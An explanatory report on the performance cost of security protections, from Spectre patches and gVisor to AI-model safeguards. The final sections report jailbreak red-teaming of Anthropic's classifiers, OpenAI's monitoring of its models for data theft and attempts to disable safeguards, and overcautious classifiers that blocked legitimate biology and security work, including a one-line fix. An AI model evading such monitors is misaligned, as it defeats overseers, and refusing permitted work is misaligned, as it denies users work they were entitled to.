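The largest cloud companies learned of the flaws months before the public did. *Protecting our Google Cloud customers from new vulnerabilities without impacting performance* (Treynor Sloss, 2018) reports that Google began protecting its servers against Meltdown and the first variant of Spectre in September 2017. After tuning, the company saw no perceptible slowdown. Google (2018) confirmed that it had put page-table isolation on all its Linux production servers, including those behind Search and Gmail.

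The second variant was harder to fix, and for several months Google thought it would have to disable the processor features that the attack exploited. In tests, this slowed many applications considerably and made their speed depend on what else was running on the same core. One of Google's engineers, Paul Turner, then invented a technique called retpoline, which barely slowed applications in Google's tests, so the company never had to decide whether to impose the slower fix on its customers. By December, Google had protected all its cloud services, and it shared the technique with other companies.

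Treynor Sloss, a Google vice-president, said no customer had filed a support ticket about the updates. That is weaker evidence than a measurement, because customers who don't know about a change may not report a small slowdown. ITPro Today reported that some customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) did notice slowdowns as it applied its patches.

Microsoft patched every server in its Azure cloud to stop customers from attacking one another, but left Windows Server customers to decide whether to enable further protection inside their rented machines. They needed it only if they ran code they didn't trust. Microsoft warned that this protection would cause a more significant slowdown, especially for programs that read and write a lot of data, and advised customers to weigh security against performance.

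### A fix that Linux developers refused to leave on

Linux developers turned on the fixes that slowed computers only a little for everyone, but were reluctant to turn on those that slowed them a lot. They had rejected Intel's original fix for the second variant of Spectre because it slowed every system call too much, and used a faster fix called retpolines instead. In November 2018, they turned on a fix that caused a large slowdown without realising how large it would be.

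The fix was STIBP, a processor mode meant to stop one thread on a hyper-threaded core from influencing predictions made for the other. *Taming STIBP* (Corbet, 2018) reports that developers enabled it by default in the forthcoming Linux 4.20 and added it to four older versions already in use. Computers slowed down, and Phoronix published benchmarks of the slowdown in *The Spectre/Meltdown Performance Impact On Linux 4.20*. According to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say on it, STIBP on existing chips turned off prediction for indirect branches.

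On 18 November, Torvalds (2018) complained in *STIBP by default.. Revert?* that performance had fallen by 50% on some workloads and that nobody had mentioned this before the change went in. Torvalds argued that people who really cared about the risk had already disabled hyper-threading, so the default should be "something that doesn't kill performance". The 50% figure was probably near the worst case. Kernel developer Jiri Kosina replied that benchmarks had given noisy, inconclusive results, and recalled Phoronix reporting losses of about 3% to 20%.

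By the end of the month, developers had removed STIBP from three of the four older versions, and the fourth was no longer receiving updates. On 1 December they merged a replacement that applied STIBP only to programs that asked for it or ran in a sandbox. Phoronix's *Reworked STIBP Code Lands In Linux 4.20 To Fix The Performance* confirmed that speed had returned to normal. Ingo Molnar, another senior developer, promised to require performance measurements before accepting any future fix of this kind.

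In those two weeks, developers had learned how much STIBP slowed computers, but nobody had shown that the attack was less dangerous than they had thought. According to Arjan van de Ven, another participant in the discussion, Intel and AMD had also recommended against enabling STIBP by default, although Intel apparently hadn't documented that advice.

### Who gave up hyper-threading?

Disabling hyper-threading can slow a computer just as much. Apple's *How to enable full mitigation for Microarchitectural Data Sampling (MDS) vulnerabilities* reports a performance loss of as much as 40% in tests in May 2019. The effect depends heavily on the workload. In a conference talk, Faggioli (2019) showed a four-core Intel machine that ran one task 30% slower without hyper-threading and another task faster.

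Operating-system developers made different choices about the same flaws. Apple and Linux both left hyper-threading on by default. Apple offered the full fix as an option. In Linux, even the setting named "full" in the kernel documentation's *MDS* page only clears the buffers, and disabling hyper-threading requires a separate option. The Chromium Projects' *Microarchitectural Data Sampling on Chrome OS* (2019) announced that Chrome OS 74, which runs on Google's laptops, would disable hyper-threading by default, although Google knew of no attacks using MDS. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system that prioritizes security, also stopped enabling it by default on Intel chips, according to TechPowerUp's *OpenBSD Turns Off Hyper-Threading to Combat Intel CPU Security Issues*.

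The difference probably comes from how people use their computers. A 40% loss on a benchmark matters much less to someone whose processor is idle most of the time. Google judged that most Chromebook owners, who mainly browse the web, wouldn't notice any loss of responsiveness, and those who ran heavier programs could turn hyper-threading back on.

Cloud companies sell processor time, so they had the most to lose from the slowdown. Most of the large ones kept hyper-threading but never let two customers share a core at the same time. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes this as a long-standing design choice. Even the smallest AWS virtual machines get a whole core, and on the cheapest plans, where customers take turns on a core, AWS clears leftover data between turns.

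When researchers disclosed L1TF in August 2018, the basic fix was to disable hyper-threading and empty part of the cache each time a virtual machine resumed, which could happen thousands of times a second. Microsoft (2018) avoided both on Azure. It used a scheduler that gives each virtual machine whole cores. It also redesigned its hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, so that each thread could reach only the data of the customer it was serving. Microsoft reported a "relatively negligible" effect on performance. The work required skilled engineers, who had already built the scheduler for Windows Server 2016 when L1TF was disclosed.

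Smaller companies had fewer options. Small hosting firms still commonly ran two customers on one core, according to ServeTheHome, so their fix was to turn hyper-threading off. In a service it ran on Amazon's hardware, VMware similarly used only one thread per core on vulnerable processors, and it acknowledged that some customers could lose capacity. Two cloud providers with the same flaw could therefore lose very different amounts of performance, depending on what they had built earlier.

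### How many machines got the patches?

The big cloud companies say they patched everything. Google and Microsoft reported complete coverage in January 2018, and AWS says it had protected all its infrastructure before the disclosure. These are the companies' own accounts, but each controlled its machines and could count them.

There is little evidence about everyone else. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Bridgeway, a security firm that analysed more than 100,000 business mobile devices and found that only 4% had the patches, according to ITPro's *Just 4% of business mobile devices are safe from Meltdown and Spectre*. Bridgeway counted them in January 2018, about a week after Apple and Google released fixes, so the figure shows that patching started slowly but not how many devices were eventually patched.

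The other figures come from surveys. Vijayan reported that the security firm Barkly asked 75 IT staff about their Windows machines in January 2018, and more than half said that barely a quarter of their vulnerable systems had received the update. A month after the update's release, a third of organisations in a Barkly survey still said that a quarter or less of their vulnerable systems had received it, according to Help Net Security's *Meltdown and Spectre will delay patching for most organizations*. CIO Dive reported another survey, in which about 70% of companies had started patching and more than a third of those had had performance problems.

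Companies may have patched slowly for reasons other than the slowdown. Microsoft offered the update only to computers with a particular setting in the Windows registry, and Barkly thought this explained the early delays. Intel also told customers twice to pause some of its patches, so companies that waited may simply have wanted patches that worked.

None of these figures shows how many operators installed the fixes and later switched them off. Bowen and Lupo point out that users can do so, and suggest that people who render images or run simulations might want to. An operator might plausibly do it on a dedicated machine that holds nothing secret, where removing the protection loses little.

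### Choosing protections by type of attacker

According to AMD's *X86 Attack Vector Controls* (2024), Linux had fixes for about 15 speculation flaws by 2024, and few people understood them or knew when to worry about them. AMD proposed that administrators choose which attackers to defend against instead of selecting fixes one at a time. Linux adopted the idea in version 6.17 in 2025, and the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'x86_bugs_for_v6.17_rc1'* describes the new controls as much friendlier.

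The Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* page encourages administrators to recover performance by turning off protections against attacks that don't apply to their systems. The controls cover attacks by a program on the kernel or on another program, by a virtual machine on its host or on another virtual machine, and between threads on one core. Protections against all of these are on by default, though Linux disables hyper-threading only if an administrator requests it. A company that runs only its own trusted software could turn off nearly all the protections. This saves performance in the same way as limiting an AI safeguard to risky requests, except that the administrator sorts whole machines in advance instead of screening each request.

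In 2025, Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, went further and removed a Spectre protection for all its users. The protection was in the software that runs general computations on Intel's graphics chips, and removing it made some of those computations up to 20% faster. Canonical's and Intel's security teams agreed that fixes in the kernel already covered the risk, so the extra layer did not "offer enough security impact to justify the current performance tradeoff". Schneier (2025) quoted this reasoning and agreed with it in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*. Tom's Hardware's *Disabling Intel Graphics Security Mitigations boosts compute performance* noted that Intel used the same setting itself, but called the security risk unknown.

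The researchers behind the L1TF Reloaded attack warned against judging flaws one at a time. They combined old vulnerabilities that were harmless individually once patched, and tested the attack on machines rented from AWS and Google Cloud. According to Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025), they attributed a false sense of security to the absence of reported real-world attacks. Canonical's decision isn't necessarily wrong, since the kernel still blocks the underlying flaw, but a team that removes a redundant layer is relying on nobody finding a way through the remaining one.

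Researchers keep finding new ways around the protections. In August 2026, *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (Bada, 2026) reported that two MIT researchers had exploited a gap of a few nanoseconds between when a processor clears its predictions and when it next uses them. They read Linux's password file in 18 minutes. AMD issued a fix, while Intel paid a bounty instead. The following month, researchers disclosed another version of the second Spectre variant, affecting Intel, AMD and Arm chips, according to *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026). It targets software that generates code as it runs, including web browsers, where the slowdown from protection had already been the slowest to shrink.

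### Why did companies accept the cost?

Companies probably installed the patches partly because they slowed every competitor at once, so nobody lost ground, but this can't be the main reason. STIBP would also have slowed every Linux user with an affected chip, and developers still withdrew it. The slowdown was also unequal. AMD's chips weren't vulnerable to Meltdown or MDS and had much smaller overheads on LEBench, yet Linux developers turned on the high-overhead fixes for Intel's chips anyway. They could do this partly because they don't lose sales when an Intel processor looks slow. An AI lab that slows down its own model could lose sales itself.

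Shared hardware explains more of what companies did. If a cloud company's customers can read one another's data, few will keep buying its service, so the company itself bears much of the loss from a leak. The best evidence for this is that in January 2018 Microsoft made protection between Azure customers compulsory but left protection inside each customer's machine optional, even though the company and the flaws were the same in both cases. Later Linux controls make a similar distinction by letting administrators turn off protections on machines that run no untrusted code.

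Early warning gave companies time to reduce the slowdown from the protections they had to install. Google began installing protections four months before customers could have known to ask for them, and used the time to find a fix that slowed its computers less. Companies that learned of the flaws in January had to use whatever fixes were available. Datadog had to add machines to one of its database clusters that month, before it knew what had caused the slowdown.

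Defaults probably mattered most for ordinary users. A typical user with a slowdown of 1% or 2% has little reason to learn about page-table isolation and turn it off. However, there is no good data on how many people changed the settings, and developers chose the defaults with performance in mind. Widespread use of the default fixes therefore shows that people tolerate small slowdowns that someone else has chosen for them, but not that they would have accepted the 30% overhead on LEBench, which few real workloads came close to.

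Many companies could also treat the slowdown as temporary. Intel was selling server chips without the Meltdown flaw by 2019, so anyone who replaced old machines on a normal schedule would eventually stop losing performance to page-table isolation. But the slowdown from the Speculative Store Bypass fix was getting worse with newer processors. Intel had reserved a way for future chips to indicate that they were immune, but by early 2022 Behrens knew of no chip that did so. At that point, Linux developers stopped applying the fix automatically to sandboxed programs.

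## Which costly protections became standard in cloud computing and software?

When Linux developers withdrew STIBP, nobody had set a limit on how much a fix could slow the system. But security researchers have a rule of thumb that companies rarely adopt a protection with an overhead above about 10%. It comes from *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013), a survey of defences against memory corruption.

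### Where the 10% figure comes from

Bugs in C and C++ programs can make them write past the end of a list or keep using memory they have already given up. Attackers can sometimes use these bugs to take over the program. Szekeres and colleagues compared 14 defences by how much they slowed standard processor benchmarks and whether anyone used them in practice. The four in use slowed the benchmarks by about 0% on average, while the averages for the other ten ranged from 5% to 116%. They concluded that techniques that slow programs by more than roughly 10% "do not tend to gain wide adoption in production environments", and noted that some people put the limit at 5%, as the rules of a Microsoft security contest did.

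The numbers fit an overhead limit of 2% at least as well as one of 10%, because every defence in use was far below 10% and one that averaged 5% had not been widely adopted. Szekeres and colleagues also called the figures "rough estimates". They had taken them from each defence's own developers, who had used different machines and sometimes different test programs.

The best evidence that speed mattered comes from a single defence, address-space layout randomization. It loads code at random addresses so that an attacker doesn't know where to find it. Most versions of Linux did this for shared libraries, where it caused almost no slowdown. They didn't do it by default for main programs, which it slowed by 10% on average and 26% at worst on 32-bit machines. The technique was the same in both cases, so the slowdown probably explains the difference.

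Later researchers treated the figure as a standard to meet. *Control-Flow Integrity* (2016) repeated both the 10% and 5% figures when discussing which defences companies were likely to adopt. *GPT Conjecture* (2019) defined an overhead below 10% as acceptable, citing some of the same low-overhead defences as the original survey.

But the survey only describes what had happened to one group of defences by 2013. A company could accept 15% overhead if the protection prevents a large enough loss, and the Spectre and Meltdown patches stayed on by default despite slowing some benchmarks by more than 10%. Four later cases give a better idea of when companies accept overhead.

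### Web encryption

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website. When a connection opens, the server does a slow calculation with its private key, and the two sides agree on a key for a much faster cipher that encrypts the rest of the traffic. A full exchange also adds two network round trips before the page starts to load.

Many people thought HTTPS was too expensive to use for everything. Google had already offered it as an option in Gmail, and made it the default for all users in January 2010. ImperialViolet's *Overclocking SSL* (2010), the write-up of a talk by Google engineers, reported that encryption took less than 1% of the processor load on the company's front-end machines, less than 10 kilobytes of memory per connection and less than 2% of network traffic. Google didn't have to add any machines. This was partly due to engineering, such as a change to the encryption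 software that cut its memory use per connection from about 50 kilobytes to about 5.

Encryption was much harder for Netflix because it added a lot of work to video servers that otherwise do little except send files. Watson (2014), Netflix's director of streaming standards, reported that HTTPS reduced the capacity of its existing servers by 30% to 53%. Replacing that capacity would take 43% to 113% more servers. According to Streaming Media's *Netflix Adding TLS to Protect User Privacy*, Watson said that Netflix couldn't absorb the loss in the short term and put the long-run cost at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Part of the loss came from having to pass the data through the web server program to encrypt it, which was inefficient.

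Netflix decided to go ahead six months later, after its engineers had worked on the servers' operating system. Watson described the remaining cost as significant but well justified by the gain in users' privacy. Intel Chip Chat's *Netflix Taps Intel Software to Protect Viewer Privacy* later put the overhead at 20% to 30% more computing, compared with the usual doubling for video. Intel was promoting its own software, so it had a reason to exaggerate the improvement. Even by Intel's figure, Netflix accepted two to three times the overhead that the rule of thumb allows. It may have helped that the overhead applied only to its video servers, not the rest of its spending.

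The rest of the web took about a decade to follow Gmail in adopting HTTPS. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that the share of page loads in Google's Chrome browser using HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020, then levelled off. In October 2026, Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening an unencrypted connection to a public site (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*).

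### Bounds checking in Google's C++ code

A bounds check confirms that a position is inside a list before the program reads or writes there. Java, Python and Rust do this automatically, but C++ traditionally doesn't. Google has on the order of a billion lines of C++ and 100,000 services that depend on it, according to a talk by Google (2025), so it can't quickly rewrite everything in a safer language.

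Google turned on safety checks in the C++ standard library, which supplies the lists and other data structures that most C++ programs use. Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) reports that the checks reduced performance by an average of 0.30% across its services, down from 0.35% before engineers found and removed an unnecessary check. Chrome had the checks from 2022, and by November 2024 they were the default on Google's servers, including performance-critical parts of Search, Gmail and YouTube. A very small number of components were still opted out, and a handful of speed-critical pieces of code skipped the checks after a safety review.

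Full checking slows programs far more. Szekeres and colleagues describe an early bounds checker for C that made programs 11 to 12 times slower, and one of the fastest at the time of the survey still added 60% overhead. Google's version adds little overhead partly because the compiler removes checks it can prove are redundant, but also because it protects less, covering the standard data structures but not code that handles memory addresses directly. Full protection is still much slower than partial protection. In one test in *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026), AddressSanitizer, a tool that checks nearly every memory access, added 106% overhead, while a set of compiler protections meant for production, combined with a safer memory allocator, added 9.4%.

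Even 0.3% is a lot of hardware at Google's size. A company with a million servers would need about 3,000 more, and Google says the change required substantial computing resources. It also took staff time. Google ran the checks in its tests for over a year, fixed hundreds of bugs they exposed, and then spent several months extending them to live services. The checks offset some of that effort by uncovering more than 1,000 bugs, and fixing them reduced one common type of crash by 30%.

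### Amazon's Nitro

AWS originally kept its customers' virtual machines apart with a hypervisor called Xen. Xen and the software that handled networking, storage and monitoring ran on the same processors as the customers' programs, and together they took as much as 30% of a machine's resources, according to All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020).

AWS started designing Nitro, a replacement for its earlier virtualization system, in 2012. It moved networking onto a separate card in 2013, then storage in 2014, and by 2017 it had moved everything else except a small new hypervisor. Every new type of AWS virtual machine since the start of 2018 has used Nitro. Nitro is also more secure than the earlier system. AWS staff can't log in to a Nitro machine, and the limited set of commands available to them gives no access to customers' data. In 2026, AWS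 added a component with a formally verified guarantee that virtual machines stay isolated (AWS, 2026).

Nitro also added little performance overhead. At Netflix, Gregg (2017) expected an overhead of 10% to 50% from the older approach, in which a modified operating system cooperates with the hypervisor. With Nitro, Gregg found that the overhead was often less than 1% and hard to measure.

The 30% and the under 1% measure different things, so they don't show a thirtyfold improvement. The 30% is capacity that AWS set aside and couldn't sell, while the under 1% is Gregg's measurement of how much a customer's program slowed down. Most of Netflix's programs already ran fast on AWS in 2014, because processors had built-in support for virtual machines by then. Programs that sent a lot of data over the network or to disks had more to gain. The work moved to cards that AWS had to design, buy and power,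 and neither figure includes their cost.

AWS had a strong commercial reason to build Nitro regardless of security. If it recovered the full 30% of capacity lost to overhead, it could sell 43% more capacity on the same processors. It had accepted that overhead for years because it couldn't have rented one machine to several unrelated customers without isolation. Customers got the cheap access to part of a server that they wanted, and the overhead came with it.

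### gVisor

Containers are a lighter way to share a machine. Each customer's program runs separately, but they all use the same operating-system kernel, so a bug in the kernel can let one program take over the whole machine. gVisor, which Google released in 2018, puts a second kernel between the program and the real one. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports that this second kernel handles 211 of Linux's 319 system calls while using only 55 calls to the real kernel, so an attacker who takes over the second kernel has few ways to reach the real one. The second kernel can open files outside the sandbox only through a separate helper program.

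Young and colleagues compared gVisor with runc, the standard software for running containers in Docker:

- Simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long.
- Large downloads took 2.8 times as long.
- Opening and closing a file outside the sandbox took 216 times as long, 518 microseconds instead of 2.4.

Docker users could switch to the gVisor sandbox, but runc remained the default. Google built gVisor into its serverless platform, which runs short programs for many customers on shared machines, and used it for every customer there.

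The slowdown on real applications can be much smaller. gVisor's *Performance Guide* explains that system-call overhead mostly affects programs that make many system calls, such as fast databases. *Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant* (Tan and He, 2021) describes how the Chinese payments company Ant Group reduced the overhead further. Ant recorded where gVisor spent its time, then changed how it scheduled work and made its timers less precise, since most of Ant's applications didn't need the extra precision. Afterwards, 70% of Ant's applications had an overhead below 1%, and another 25% were below 3%. Ant was running more than 100,000 copies of gVisor by then.

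The engineers who reported those results contribute to gVisor and could tune it for their own applications. They give no figure for the remaining 5%. A typical Docker user would have had to use the standard version. gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) later announced a faster way to intercept system calls, which anyone could use by changing one setting.

### Two ways a costly protection spreads

| Protection | Cost at launch or in first tests | Cost after engineering | Default or optional | Adoption |
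|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web encryption at Google | Under 1% of front-end processor load (2010) | No later figure | Optional, then default for Gmail in 2010 | Across the web, 30–45% of Chrome page loads in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020 |
| Video encryption at Netflix | 43–113% more servers (2014) | 20–30% more computing | Default on devices that could handle it | Netflix decided to deploy it six months after reporting the first tests |
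| Bounds checking at Google | 0.35% | 0.30% | Default, with a few exceptions | Chrome in 2022, servers by 2024 |
| Virtual-machine isolation at AWS | Up to 30% of a machine's resources | Slowdown often under 1% | Default | Five years from design to full system, and all new machine types since 2018 |
| gVisor | System calls 2.2 times slower, file opens 216 times slower (2019) | Under 1% for 70% of Ant's applications (2021) | Optional in Docker, built into Google's serverless platform | Over 100,000 copies at Ant within about three years |

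One way to spread a costly protection is to make it cheaper. This favours large companies, because the engineering costs about the same however many machines benefit. Suppose a team costs $10 million a year and can reduce an overhead from 10% to 2%. A lab that spends $10 billion a year on inference would save $800 million. A company that spends $50 million would save $4 million, less than the team costs, so it would be better off accepting the 10% overhead, doing without the protection, or waiting for someone else to publish the improvement. Google, Netflix and Ant all shared at least some of their work, which lowered the cost for smaller companies.

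The other way is to limit the protection to customers who ask for it or clearly need it. Someone who runs code from strangers can turn on gVisor, while everyone else keeps the faster option. The protection may stay optional permanently, but sometimes it later becomes the default. Chrome introduced its warning about unencrypted sites as a setting in 2022. It then tried the warning on a small share of users and found that the median user saw fewer than one a week. In 2026, it turned the warning on for the more than one billion people who had chosen extra protection, and six months later for everyone.

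Optional protections don't solve the problem of externalities, though. A customer might pay an AI company extra to encrypt their own data while a model processes it, but has little reason to pay for protecting the company's model weights. Optional protections also leave gaps. Thompson and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one unencrypted connection, so users remained exposed even after nearly all traffic was encrypted.

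### What the successful cases leave out

All four of these protections succeeded to some extent, which makes them a biased sample. Companies rarely publish the result when they test a protection, find that it slows everything by 25% and drop it. They do publish good results, often to promote something. Google released its 2010 figures to persuade other websites to adopt HTTPS, and AWS uses Nitro to sell cloud services. Companies could have quietly rejected or adopted many other protections with moderate overheads, leaving no public data.

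Szekeres and colleagues avoid part of this problem by including defences that nobody used. But they compare research prototypes with finished products, which often have low overhead because a company had already decided to use them and paid engineers to speed them up. A 2014 survey of video encryption would have listed Netflix's as unused and its overhead as too high. A survey a few years later would have listed it as in use, with lower overhead. Both entries would seem to show that only protections with low overhead spread, even though the overhead fell partly because Netflix wanted the protection enough to reduce it.

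People can also blame overhead for failures that had other causes, such as poor compatibility. Seven of the ten unused defences in the survey didn't work properly with existing software libraries that lacked the same protection. The only unused defence with no listed compatibility problem had an overhead of 60%. Szekeres and colleagues blame compatibility, rather than speed, for the failure of two of the faster ones. gVisor also has compatibility problems. In 2019 it didn't support 108 of Linux's system calls, so some programs might not have run on it at all, and Google Cloud listed both compatibility and overhead as drawbacks of using it.

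The effort of installing a protection may matter more than either. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) argues that engineering effort often decides whether companies adopt a memory protection, although it still considers overhead the main obstacle for software-only defences. Web encryption shows how long effort can delay even a protection with little overhead. Google had shown in 2010 that HTTPS needed almost no extra computing, yet more than half of Chrome's page loads still didn't use it five years later. When Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page loads in 2025, they found that for many of them switching wasn't especially hard but hadn't received attention.

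## What do safeguards on a model's behaviour cost?

As with gVisor, the first version of Anthropic's safeguard classifiers added a lot of overhead, and engineers later removed most of it. The classifiers screen requests and answers for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse such requests, but users can get around that training with jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. Universal jailbreaks are the most worrying kind, because one method works on most of the dangerous questions in a subject.

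### How Anthropic made its classifiers cheaper

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers that guard against jailbreaks, one for users' prompts and one for Claude's answers. Anthropic trained them on many example conversations, which Claude generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. A prototype resisted attacks well but refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing. An updated version reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing computing use by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, wasn't statistically significant.

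*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three further changes. The first replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with its prompt. This was harder to fool but used 50% more computing than the older pair, because a larger model now read the answers.

The second change was a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. The small one can afford many false alarms, since a false alarm leads only to a second check. It costs about a third as much to run as the large one and passes on about 10% of traffic. If screening everything with the large classifier costs 1, the cascade costs:

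1/3 + (0.10 × 1) = 0.43

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or 77%. Reducing the second stage's overhead to zero would therefore cut the remaining overhead by less than a quarter, so Anthropic needed a first stage with less overhead.

The third change was to use a linear probe as the first stage. As a model processes each token, its layers produce lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. This adds very little computation because the model has already produced the activations. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

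When training the probe, Anthropic averaged its scores over 16 tokens to keep one odd token from setting off a false alarm. Each training exchange had only one label, although harmful exchanges often start harmlessly. Anthropic therefore gave the most weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that training wouldn't penalise it for scoring a harmless opening as harmless.

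In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then averages the two scores, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing, with the older pair at 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusal rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
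| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cascade reduces compute by a factor of 5.4 relative to the exchange classifier. Its structure accounts for a factor of 2.3 (1/0.43), and the rest came from newer classifier models and more efficient software.

### What the 1% is a percentage of

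Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1%. The table's 3.5 is a percentage of the older classifiers' cost rather than of Claude's, so the two figures are consistent. If the older pair added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude, the new system adds 3.5% of 23.7%, or about 0.8%. This is only a rough check, since Anthropic measured the 23.7% on an earlier Claude model.

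The claimed 40-fold reduction uses another baseline, the exchange classifier at 150. Compared with the older pair, the reduction is about 29-fold.

The 1% figure is also calculated for a system protecting Claude Opus 4.0, whereas Anthropic tested the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The amount of computing the classifier needs depends on how much text it reads, so the percentage overhead is higher when the protected model uses less computing. If Sonnet needed a fifth as much computing as Opus for the same text, a 1% overhead on Opus would be 5% on Sonnet.

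The refusal figures have a similar problem. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the older pair, it refused 0.073% of real traffic. Against that baseline, the drop is about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the exchange classifier or the cascade. Its 0.05% is the share of real traffic it would have refused during a month-long trial in which it blocked nothing.

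### Did the cheaper system still stop attacks?

Anthropic pays outsiders to attack its classifiers, a practice called red-teaming. In tests of the prototype, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months without finding a universal jailbreak. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight forbidden questions. Four of them got answers to all eight, and Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak. In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, red-teamers found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

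One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is the lowest rate in the table, but the counts are too small to prove that the final system is stronger. Red-teamers would have found three or four vulnerabilities at the older pair's rate and fewer than two at the cascade's, so finding only one could be partly luck. Anthropic had also changed the questions and the rewards between rounds. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

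The reduction in computing is much better established. Anthropic's newer classifiers use about 97% less than the older pair, and the tests showed no sign that this made them weaker.

### What Google and OpenAI disclose

Google found similar savings when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) notes that checking every request with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. A cascade that uses Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's result is inconclusive made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. If screening every request with a full model adds 100% to the cost, screening at a fiftieth of that expense adds about 2%.

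Google has since put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. The probes did worse on long prompts unless Google redesigned them, and training them on long prompts would have cost over ten times as much. The probes also did little to stop attackers who kept adapting their methods.

OpenAI reports a much higher overhead for a different kind of safeguard, which monitors its own models for misbehaviour such as unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to disable safeguards. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers. Probes check every token and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, followed by human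 responders.

The 20% overhead applies only to monitored work. In August 2026, OpenAI monitored training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and all tool use by the stronger Astra model. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI wouldn't pass the cost on to customers and hadn't disclosed how much of its computing it monitored. If it monitored a quarter of its inference, the overhead would be 5% of its total inference.

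That estimate was for internal research. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it extended the monitoring to all tool use by customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" but gives no percentage.

Monitoring an agent probably costs more than screening a chat because each step can look harmless even when the whole sequence isn't. An investigator may have to read hours of activity to understand what the agent was doing. OpenAI's system was also new in August, and Anthropic's experience suggests that engineers can find large savings after the first version. But OpenAI already uses probes as the first layer, the step that saved Anthropic the most.

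### When safeguards block legitimate work

A classifier may cost more in lost performance than in computing. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent requests on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

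That could be far more often than in the earlier trial, though the new rate is per session and the earlier one, 0.05%, was per request. If a session has 20 independent requests, each with a 0.05% chance of being blocked, about 1% of sessions will have a block. The new safeguards also covered more subjects, including cybersecurity.

Biologists were among the users most affected. Anthropic said it started with a very broad biology classifier because the alternative was to delay the model's release until it had a more precise one. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company reduced biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

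These blocks fall unevenly, so the average rate understates how often they affect some users. If biologists send 1% of requests and receive all the blocks, an overall block rate of 0.05% means that Claude blocks 5% of their requests.

Cybersecurity customers had similar complaints. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior engineer describes asking Claude to look for security problems in a product they were building. Claude found one that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it from making the change. The engineer could have applied for an exemption from the safeguards, but that meant waiting several business days, submitting identity documents and giving up any exemption from data retention. The engineer argues that criminals can avoid all this by using open models with their safeguards removed. If so, some of the blocks slow defenders more than attackers.

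The blocks also made Fable 5 harder to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't test it fully because it refused some prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, this happened every time. Some testers also withheld their private questions because of Anthropic's data-retention policy. A lab that adopts restrictions like these may therefore find it harder to prove to customers that its model is better.

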